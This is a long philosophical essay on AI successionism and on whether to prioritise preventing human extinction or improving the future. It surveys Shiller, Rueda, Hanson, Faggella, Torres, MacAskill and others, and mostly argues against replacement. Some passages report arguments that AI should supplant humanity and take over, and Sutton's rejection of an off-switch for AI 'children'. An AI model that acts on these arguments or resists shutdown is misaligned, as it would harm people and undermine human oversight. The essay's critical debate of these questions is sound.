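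## If humans will be replaced anyway, should they choose better replacements?

Some people who expect humans to disappear conclude that we should take more care over what comes next. In one version of this idea, summed up by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Varieties of Doom*, unmodified humans won't be able to compete, so something will succeed them, and the only choice is between strange enhanced humans and strange AI. Successionists hold that AI may or should replace humanity as its rightful heir.

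Successionists can accept the pessimist's premise (1), that beings like present humans will disappear, but they reject premise (2), that prevention is worthwhile only if such beings persist. They therefore have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe this century, because the successors would never exist if everyone died first.

### From better children to a better species

The philosophical case grew out of the philosopher Julian Savulescu's argument that people having a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. In a 2009 chapter that Rueda quotes, he applied similar reasoning to the species. Posthumans could have longer and better lives than ours, and he thought this might give us reason to "save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing our own species.

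Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) turned this thought into a proposal. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every morally important way, so that they can fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that leaving out human failings, such as cruelty and the decay of old age, will be fairly easy.

Shiller's argument starts from climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves now if this harmed later generations much more than it benefited us, even though the people who suffer would not have existed without our policies. Shiller infers that we should also make the future much better when we would sacrifice little to do so. Because different policies bring different people into existence, a policy can rarely make any particular person in the far future worse off. A rule against lowering later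 people's welfare must therefore forbid choosing the worse-off population, and Shiller thinks it should equally require choosing the better-off one. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if we gave no weight to the benefits, we could hardly do anything.

Land and energy are limited, and Shiller thinks artificial creatures could make better use of them. He concludes that once people can create beings whose lives are significantly better than human lives, humanity should arrange its own extinction. People would do this without killing anyone, either by having artificial children instead of biological ones or by making each generation much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't say that anyone would be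 obliged to take part, and he accepts that people may have a right to have children.

A voluntary plan seems unlikely to end in extinction. Suppose that 95 per cent of eight billion people gave up having children and the other 5 per cent had three children per couple. If their descendants also had three children per couple, each generation would be one and a half times as large as the one before, and after eight generations, or about 160 years, a generation would number more than ten billion. For humanity to die out, nearly everyone would have to agree to the plan and keep agreeing, or somebody would have to stop the people who didn't from having children.

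Shiller responds to several reasons for keeping humans. One is that struggle and weakness give life depth. He answers that designers could include whatever weaknesses improve a life, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right ones. Others might prefer to improve humans, but he expects designing a new mind to be easier than repairing an old one, and improved humans would still need farmland. To those who value diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that small communities of humans could remain.

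That last concession matters more than he suggests. If a token population can survive on very few resources, the argument from resources no longer requires humans to go extinct, only to use less. They could do that by having fewer children or living more efficiently.

Shiller admits that a sceptic may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. This doubt is probably the best reply for now. If we wrongly believed that our replacements were conscious, a world we expected to be full of superb lives would contain none, and there might be nobody left to notice the mistake.

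### What would posthumans want?

Rueda states a more general principle, the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, under which there is a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than the human one. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible and doesn't mind who enjoys it, might infer a duty of self-extinction. For example, if posthumans were twice as well off as humans, a posthuman world with six billion inhabitants would contain more welfare than a human world with ten billion.

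Rueda sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. His first objection is that many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, at least for a time, and one group might dominate or attack the other. A supporter of the principle could say that a mixed world is still better than one with no posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle calls for complete replacement, so a mixed world would fall short of its aim and still involve most of the upheaval.

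His second objection is that the principle is unfair to the generations in between. They would pay for the research and live through the disruption, and money that might have reduced poverty would go to enhancement instead. Animals would suffer in the experiments. Defenders can reply that the people in between would benefit from enhancement too, and that posthuman lives might be good enough to outweigh any sacrifice. But posthumans may never exist. If an asteroid struck halfway through the programme, for example, people would have made the sacrifices without any posthumans to benefit from them.

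These objections depend on how the change comes about, and would be much weaker if enhancement were cheap and popular. Rueda's third objection, which he calls the alignment problem, is harder to answer. It arises because we don't know what posthumans would value. Nick Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, argues that an experience valuable to members of one species may be worthless to members of another. Bostrom has replied that we already value intelligence, health and long life, so we have reason to want more of them. But he also says that we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. Rueda points out that this makes it hard to plan for posthumans' welfare.

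We can help other animals without sharing their point of view, but we can observe what a dog enjoys, and nobody can observe a posthuman. Rueda adds that posthumans might become dissatisfied too and seek their own extinction to make way for something better. If every species had to give way whenever a better one was possible, perhaps none would ever get to settle down and enjoy the world it had inherited.

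### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a more modest proposal in *Human Extinction and AI*. They think humans have great value and should avoid extinction. But if a slow disaster such as runaway climate change made extinction unavoidable, they think people should build humanoid robots to preserve some of what was good about humanity.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to study her sick daughter so closely that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Such robots might learn a person's voice, tastes, memories and affections, but could leave out antisocial tendencies. Building billions of them would probably be impossible, so not everyone could be copied. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that an algorithm might be fairer than people at choosing who is copied.

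They accept that the robots would probably not be conscious, at least not as we are, and that much of humanity's value would therefore be lost. But they think some of that value would survive, because the robots could still cooperate and make sacrifices for one another.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that successors without consciousness would be worth creating. He asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, playing the piano brilliantly but hearing nothing. He also imagines a world where programs keep making discoveries in every field but no conscious observer notices. It is difficult to see why anyone should work hard to create such a world.

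Lavazza and Vilaça have a better argument for robots that feel nothing. They might restart life from simple chemicals, or speed up the evolution of surviving organisms, until conscious beings like us existed again. The robots would then be valuable in the way a seed bank is. This fits Greaves's view that AI without feelings could take over without catastrophe if it went on to create many beings with good lives.

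Erler also worries that the plan gives up on humanity too soon, since the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. The plan would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligent AI, because friendly robots powerful enough to stop that AI from interfering with the succession could presumably also stop it from killing everyone. Still, Erler thinks it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. He advises concentrating on successors that would be conscious. He calls extinction "benign" if the species disappears but its members live on in another form.

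People can build artificial successors in case humanity dies out without recommending that it die out. Of all the arguments for such successors, this one gives the least support to humans stepping aside while they can still carry on.

### Are AIs our children?

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson answers people who fear replacement by arguing that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" rather than rival aliens. He defines genes as whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but he thinks that most human "genes" have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and a love of music, and that those systems will pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that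 fighting AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection promotes instincts that make us favour our descendants.

He compares people who want to hold back AI with people who want to stop anyone leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day become more powerful. He argues that before there are any settlers, there is no general evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant and not another.

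Hanson is right that inheritance can be cultural. By Patten's test, a culture continues if its existing members bring up the next generation, whoever the children's biological parents are. An AI that grew up among people and adopted their traditions might pass. But the appeal to natural selection is weak. Selection would also favour a man who donated sperm to every clinic that would accept it, and few men think it's a mistake not to. The comparison with space doesn't justify replacement either, because when settlers leave for Mars, the people who stay behind can go on having children.

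The AI researcher Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AIs to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

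No decent parent would want the button, but parents don't treat a toddler as an independent adult either. Before a child is born, its parents can also be sure that it will feel pain, and fairly sure that it will want company and grow fond of the people who look after it, because every known generation of children has been much the same. The makers of a new kind of mind have no earlier generations to judge from.

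Manufacture therefore affects how confident we can be, but it doesn't make a successor's life less valuable. Shiller calls it morally irrelevant that artificial creatures would be made of silicon and wouldn't be born in the usual way. If they can suffer and love, he is surely right, just as we don't think less of a child because they were conceived by IVF.

The difference matters more when we ask who gets to decide. A company that builds a replacement for humanity is choosing for everyone's family, unlike a couple who adopt a robot instead of having a baby. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, objects that most people want their children to inherit the future. He thinks the main ways to put successionism into practice are force and trickery, and that neither would make it right. Successionists might also persuade people, but they haven't done so yet.

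### The worthy successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella campaigns publicly for the idea and interviews researchers about what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he considers a successor worthy if its power and wisdom would make you happy to let it, rather than humans, "determine the future path of life itself". One of his interviews, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, is with the British astrophysicist Martin Rees. According to the podcast page, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone and thinks losing our species would be less tragic than wasting the chance of a far more diverse future.

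Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the subject that the journalist Sigal Samuel attended in New York in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, though it may not be the best torch. If AI could spread consciousness further and experience kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he said, perhaps we should let it.

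People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, but they didn't all want the same future. Some hoped to live for centuries or upload their minds, so that a version of humanity would continue. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company said he would be content if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

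It is unclear how many people agree with them. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks there are few such people but that they hold very influential positions.

Faggella's comparison doesn't favour extinction, because one torch can light another without going out. To show that humans should also disappear, he would need something like Shiller's claim that humans use up resources their successors need. Faggella's definition also raises the question of who has to prefer the successor. Samuel thinks the average person would find the group's views repugnant. If a successor is worthy only when people in general would gladly hand over to it, nobody has yet shown that any successor is worthy.

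The essay *Alignment and succession*, which credits the researcher Andrew Critch with the word "successionism", separates the claim that AI should make the important decisions from the claim that the world could be as good or better if AIs were the only beings with experiences. People might accept only the first claim and let an incorruptible AI run their government while they went on living much as before. Or they might accept only the second, believing that AIs could have wonderful lives but still wanting humans to decide whether to create them.

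Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the new label makes a widespread ambition look limited to a few extremists. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism because they don't want a separate kind of AI to take over, but want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that this would end *Homo sapiens* just as surely, and expects the two camps to argue increasingly in public about which kind of replacement is better.

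Some people say they want posthumans and ordinary humans to live together, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it totally implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could spend on other things, so posthumans would have no reason to keep them.

Torres is right that someone can oppose successionism and still welcome the end of the species, but Torres's examples are less convincing as evidence of how many people do. One is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. A person who hopes for enhancement may be naive about its consequences without wanting them. The powerful also may not always get rid of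 the useless. People keep nature reserves on land they could farm, although the animals outside them have often done badly.

### An heir is not a reason to die

The fact that humans will be gone in a million years doesn't permit anyone to wipe them out this century, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that his victim was mortal. That remains true even though replacement seems easier to accept if we can't keep our place anyway and could give it up gracefully to someone who deserves it.

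Shiller could fairly reply that he isn't proposing to kill anyone, and that people are free not to have children. But then the inevitability of our end plays no part in his argument. His reason to replace humans depends on how much better, if at all, artificial lives would be than human ones, whether humans are sure to disappear or could last forever.

Our eventual disappearance is a reason to think about our successors. People make wills because they know they will die, and they are sensible to choose their heirs carefully. But having a good heir is not a reason to die sooner. Even if a niece would spend the family's money better than her uncle does, that is at most a reason for him to give her some of it now.

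According to Kulveit, many successionists argue that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treat this as support for the kinds that are likely to happen if nobody prevents them. He thinks humans are still far from being as wise as they could be, individually or collectively, and should become wiser before they consider handing over to successors. Much of his essay explains why successionism might spread, for instance because it lets people who build dangerous technology see themselves as heroes. As one of his readers complained, this explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, but his objection to the successionists' reasoning doesn't depend on it.

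Someone who cares only about the quality of future lives, not whose they are, also has a reason to wait. Suppose a century of human life is worth 1, a century of conscious successors is worth 2, and a century of successors that feel nothing is worth 0. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 × 1,000, or 1,200, over 1,000 centuries.

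If humans instead spend a century finding out whether the successors would be conscious, and replace themselves only if the answer is yes, the total is about 1,599. The century of waiting is worth 1. There is a 60 per cent chance that the remaining 999 centuries are worth 2 each, and a 40 per cent chance that they are worth 1 each. If humans learned nothing from the research and replaced themselves anyway, the total would be only 0.2 lower than if they had done so immediately.

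Waiting is less attractive if humans might die out in the meantime and leave no successors. With a 10 per cent chance of that at the end of the century, waiting is still worth about 1,440. Even if the successors themselves faced no risk, the risk to humans would have to reach about 25 per cent before immediate replacement was better. These figures are invented, but there is a general reason to wait, which is that surviving humans can still hand over later, and once they have died out they can't come back if their successors turn out to feel nothing.

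### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

The successionists' best answer is that humans' reluctance to step aside is a form of bigotry. In 2015, according to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside.

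Samuel replies that value is always value *to someone*, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who would sacrifice people for more intelligence or complexity in the universe. It works less well against Faggella, because a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, reject Williams's view that being human can matter to us without further justification, since a racist could say the same about race. They also doubt what Williams infers from our readiness to rescue humans from a burning building. If we learned that the people inside were permanently unconscious, most of us would be much less willing to risk a rescue. They argue that we mainly value those inside for being persons, who can think and make choices. Patrone (2013),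 in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, takes Williams's side against Savulescu.

Yet Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think there is a better defence. They suggest that humans share a weaker form of the valuable relationship that permits us to favour our own families. Together, humans have developed their distinctive abilities and produced science, art and a great deal of happiness. A shared past like this can justify loyalty in a way that a shared skin colour can't. If we had to choose between saving humanity and saving a more valuable alien civilisation, they think we could permissibly save humanity, at least up to a point.

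They apply this to replacement as well. Even if superior posthumans would clearly be better from an impartial point of view, our partiality can give us reason to refuse to make way for them. Savulescu had suggested in 2009 that we might have reason to create superior lives instead of continuing the human line, and he later helped write one of the best arguments for declining to do so. The two positions are compatible, because a good reason to create better lives can still be outweighed.

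Some successionists don't feel this loyalty. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AI, and didn't expect either to be closer to the commenter's own values in the ways that matter. That may be a reasonable attitude to the distant future. But replacing humanity this century would also mean giving up the next few generations, who would be much more like us, and many people alive now badly want to have children.

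Another commenter thought that an appeal to loyalty could backfire, because if humans may defend their place in the world simply because it is theirs, AIs could claim the same right and take over. The reply is that loyalty has limits. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not rob the neighbours to do it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu hold that the claims of persons are generally stronger than reasons of partiality, and that we can refuse to create superior beings because nobody is harmed by not being created. Once conscious successors exist, they have claims of their own, and it would be wrong to switch them off merely for not being human, even if we had every right not to build them.

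## Should effort go to preventing extinction or to guiding the change?

People who reject the successionists' plans may still expect humans to change a great deal. They can try to prevent extinction or to influence what humanity turns into, but a donation to one task can't go to the other. Influencing the change depends on preventing extinction, because only survivors can guide a transformation or hold it back. This is true even if the pessimist is right that transformation destroys everything of value, which seems to favour working on the transformation instead.

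### Keeping the choice open

One argument for putting survival first doesn't depend on how good posthuman life would be. People in 2300 who regret having edited their children's genes may be able to reverse the edits, perhaps using old genetic records, but nobody could reverse an extinction in 2100. Anyone unsure whether transformation would be a loss can therefore prefer survival and leave the question to later people, who will know more about it.

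The argument assumes that those later people will be able to change course and will want to. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine a version about settling other planets, where most future beings might live. If humanity survives, later people can still decide against settlement, and the benefit of leaving them that decision is called option value. To decide better than we could, they would need better values, more knowledge or more willingness to act on moral reasons. They would also have to resist the economic rewards of expansion and stop every group from leaving. Small improvements in these respects achieve nothing if they aren't enough to prevent settlement.

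Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that option value is missing in the futures where it would matter most. Successors decent enough to call off a bad project would probably have carried it out fairly humanely anyway. In the worst futures, the powerful are cruel or indifferent, so they won't call anything off.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 50 per cent chance of a future worth +1, a 25 per cent chance of a mildly bad one worth −0.2, and a 25 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −1.8. The average is zero. If successors in the mildly bad future raised its value to zero, the average would rise to only 0.05. It would rise to 0.45 if successors in the terrible future did so instead, but they are the least likely to try. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model, where the value of the future very probably lies between −0.9 and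 0.9, the option is worth 0.07.

The condition about willingness is a problem for gradual change too. The hypothetical families who edited away their grief might always have the technology to restore it, but nobody would want to use it. In a future produced by competition, people might want to go back but not dare to, because their rivals wouldn't go back.

People could also use new technology to close off the choice deliberately. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never end. A less obvious danger is that rulers might design citizens to approve of them, which would make spying unnecessary. Individuals might even lock in their own beliefs. A religious believer, for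 example, could alter their brain so that no evidence could ever shake their faith.

A short period of control might be enough to begin this. A government that has entrenched itself for a while may use that time to entrench itself for longer, a process MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. History has been in constant flux so far, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot.

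Extinction may also be less final than the argument supposes. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If we take both chances as one half, there is only a one in four chance that the region would stay empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements would be as good as we are.

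That discount applies to people who are impartial between civilisations, but not to the person premise (2) describes, who cares only about beings like present humans. That person would not accept clever gorillas as a substitute, so the loss is most complete for them.

### Will our descendants want what we want?

If survival doesn't reliably keep the choice open, more depends on what surviving humanity is likely to do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk have positive expected value on many moral views, relying heavily on an assumption about posthuman values. They compare what posthumans will want for others with what we would want after long and careful reflection. Posthumans could pursue what we would value, what we would hate, or something we would be indifferent to, such as arranging pebbles.

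Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect posthuman values to fall somewhere between matching ours and being unrelated to them. Posthumans who cared about moral questions would have more time and knowledge than we do to work out the answers. If their values instead drifted at random, they would be very unlikely to become the exact opposite of ours, because there are so many things a mind could want. If posthuman values do fall in this range, posthumans' deliberate efforts would do more good than harm on average. This argument doesn't require posthumans to have human bodies or customs, so it directly challenges premise (2).

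But indifference can do enormous damage. Farmers caged hens to get cheap eggs, not to make them suffer. Posthumans who cared only about pebbles might run vast numbers of digital minds as pebble-sorters without asking how the work felt to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think that a little kindness could outweigh much more neglect, because a mind designed to be happy would produce far more happiness than a mind designed for work would produce misery with the same resources.

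That is a guess about minds nobody has made, and other guesses can reverse the result. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future that spreads today's humans and animals through space. Its value was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they weighted it by the square root of that number. Neither rule is obviously right, but the second gives animals with few neurons much more weight relative to people. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a hundredth as much as a person under the second rule, and a ten-thousandth as much under the first.

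Natural selection might also remove concern for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that selection among far-sighted agents would favour patience over selfishness, since patient altruists would also gather power and save it for later. Tomasik doubts that such altruists would outcompete governments and companies focused on the medium term. He notes that humane values have only mild control over the world now, and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

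*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reports that extinction looked more like a possible lesser evil once the team behind the paper considered how bad the future could be. The team had committed to criticising the case for preventing extinction before it began, and its members started with little background knowledge, so their arguments deserve more weight than the fact that they reached this conclusion.

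In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a more fundamental criticism. He grants for the sake of argument that only consequences matter, but denies that we must choose whatever is best on average. We may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the argument for delaying extinction may then become an argument for hastening it. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth +1 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −1. The average is +0.2, which is better than an empty world at 0. But one cautious rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain multiplied by the *square* of its probability. This values survival at −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, which is worse than an empty world.

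Almost nobody would accept that as a reason to kill people, and anyone who thinks consequences aren't all that matters can reject it. But it does weaken the argument that survival is a gamble with good odds. However, something else may replace humanity if it dies out, so a cautious person should also ask how badly those replacements might behave.

A less speculative part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case is that work against engineered plagues and nuclear war also prevents disasters that humanity would survive. Such disasters are much more likely than extinction and might leave behind harsher, less cooperative societies. By their rough estimate, preventing these disasters increases the work's long-term benefit by about half. People who expect little from posthumans therefore have a reason to support much of the same work.

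### Making the future better

MacAskill has argued that people who care about the long term may be focusing on the wrong problem. In a series of essays that begins with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he compares Surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent loss of control, with Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) credits Fin Moorhouse as co-author of two of the essays.

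Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Eliminating the risk of extinction would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, which raises expected value by 2 per cent of the best future. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise expected value by 72 per cent of the best future, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best would achieve as much as eliminating the risk entirely.

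If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the quality of the future as a fraction of the best one, the ratio of the gain from improving the future to the gain from preventing extinction is *S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*].

| Chance of survival | Quality of the future if humanity survives | Gain from perfecting quality, relative to gain from removing danger |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
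| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |

The first three rows are MacAskill's. The last row uses the same formula but assumes that an ordinary good future would already be most of what anyone could hope for, which makes the two problems equally large. MacAskill rejects that assumption because he thinks a common-sense utopia, a world like ours without its worst faults, might be much closer in value to the present than to the best possible future. His figures depend on that view as much as on any estimate of danger.

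Even if MacAskill is right about the size of the problem, it may be hard to do anything about it. He regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and for that reason says only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. If the Flourishing problem is 36 times as large as the extinction problem, work on Flourishing breaks even when the same money solves one thirty-sixth as large a share of it. He suggests preventing any small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as obedience, and deciding carefully who may settle space and what rights digital minds will have. He wants to aim for "viatopia", a society that can find its own way to a very good future, with many moral views and many possible futures still available, rather than for one particular utopia.

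Pessimists have more reason to pursue this agenda than to resign themselves. If altered descendants are likely to lose what we value, then helping them keep slightly more of it could be worth a great deal. Someone who thinks that no altered descendant could ever matter can't accept that reason, but could still work to slow the change down. Both efforts need time that an early extinction would take away.

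### A week of argument

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. In March 2025 it hosted a week-long debate on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Toby Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* for the debate defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation might count as survival. One voter ignored this definition because they thought it was too far from the ordinary meaning.

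Like Bostrom's definition of humanity, this definition of extinction assumes much of what the pessimist denies. It also reclassifies a lot of work on preventing extinction as work on improving the value of the future. One participant thought most of the risk from AI belonged in the second category, because an AI takeover would usually leave something intelligent behind. Another put the chance of extinction in this broad sense at about 1 per cent this century. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone and to have no moral importance itself put it above 50 per cent within five years.

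A few voters held views close to premise (3). One wrote that humans will go extinct at some point, so reducing the risk "just kicks the can down the road". This voter saw no impartial difference between extinction in 500 years and in 600, and no value in adding happy people to the world. Someone replied that most people alive today probably want their family, culture or species to have happy descendants, and that this is a reason to prevent extinction even if creating happy people isn't good in itself. The first voter agreed, but thought most people's concern doesn't extend much beyond their grandchildren.

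Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they doubted that anyone could steer the far future. One asked for an example of future-focused work from twenty years ago that still made a difference. Others worried that their own ideas of a good future would look as bad in a century as many ideas from 1925 look now. A related sample question for the accompanying *Existential Choices Symposium* was whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Most people want to avoid being killed, but they disagree about what should happen to human nature.

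Another voter suggested getting through the first years of new technologies, when some of them may be most dangerous, and improving the future afterwards. This is good advice if people can still change the future by then. But as the same voter pointed out, AI might permanently set the values that govern the future during the same years when it is most likely to kill everyone. If so, people cannot safely wait until the danger has passed to start improving the future.

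### Survival, but not at any price

Some people give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. To them, a vast population of altered descendants mainly means many chances for suffering. If they give suffering *k* times the weight of happiness, a future's value is its happiness minus *k* times its suffering. A future with twenty units of happiness for every unit of suffering is then good if *k* is 10 and bad if *k* is 30. Some go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony.

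Their examples in the debate were mostly of beings without power. One voter suggested that a battery hen would have been better off if her wild ancestors had lost their habitat before anyone domesticated them. Others feared that people would treat digital minds the way they treat livestock now. Posthumans could be happy and still keep trillions of digital minds in such conditions.

People who make this complaint reject survival that includes suffering, so a transformation could even answer it. Posthumans who couldn't feel agony, and who refused to create anything that could, might be preferable to humans.

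People who argue against working to prevent extinction don't necessarily want humans to die out. In the comments on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, one reader points out that most people in the effective altruism community who hold such views don't endorse causing extinction, and another argues that an impartial concern for suffering supports cooperation and non-violence. Conflict, polarisation and careless development of AI make both extinction and mass suffering more likely, so anyone who wants to prevent either outcome has reason to work against all three.

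Without humans, wild animals could go on starving and being eaten for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody who might one day help them. Other civilisations might also take humanity's place. If the chance of that is *p*, and they would cause *x* times as much net harm as humans, then human survival is less bad than extinction whenever *px* is greater than 1. With *p* at 75 per cent, as MacAskill's rough figures imply, the replacements would have to cause over a third more harm than humans. Nobody knows whether they would. Someone with this view therefore has more reason to work on preventing the worst futures, such as those with enslaved digital minds, than to put much effort into making extinction less likely.

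### What the living could object to

All of these estimates depend on a future that nobody can foresee. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's 2017 paper, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on it. The paper uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people can object to a principle only because of how it would affect someone. People who never exist can't be worse off for it, so their absence isn't grounds for an objection, and neither is the loss of civilisation or rational life in itself. Extinction can instead be wrong because of the pain, early death and psychological trauma it would bring to existing people. That trauma might include despair at knowing that no one will come after them.

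The pessimist has to accept these reasons too, and they justify a lot of spending. Suppose vaccine factories and a worldwide watch for new diseases would cut the chance that everyone dies in the next twenty years by one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent eight million deaths on average. Contractualists generally don't add up different people's losses, but they can consider the benefit to each person, which is a one-in-a-thousand cut in the risk of an early death. If the programme cost 40 billion dollars, or five dollars per person, it is hard to see who could reasonably object.

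The same reasons don't justify giving extinction priority over other disasters. A 2 per cent chance of a plague that kills a tenth of humanity amounts to 16 million expected deaths, twice the number of lives the programme would save, even though seven billion people would survive such a plague. On these grounds, governments should spend most on whatever is expected to kill the most people alive at the time.

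A refuge could allow five thousand people to survive a plague that killed everyone else, and to rebuild afterwards. Counting only the benefits to people who already exist, it would save five thousand lives and spare others some despair, and the money would almost certainly do more good in the vaccine factories. For Parfit, the refuge might be the most valuable building on Earth. A pessimist who thinks delay is worth little would fund the factories, even though people born in the first few thousand years after the plague would probably be much like us.
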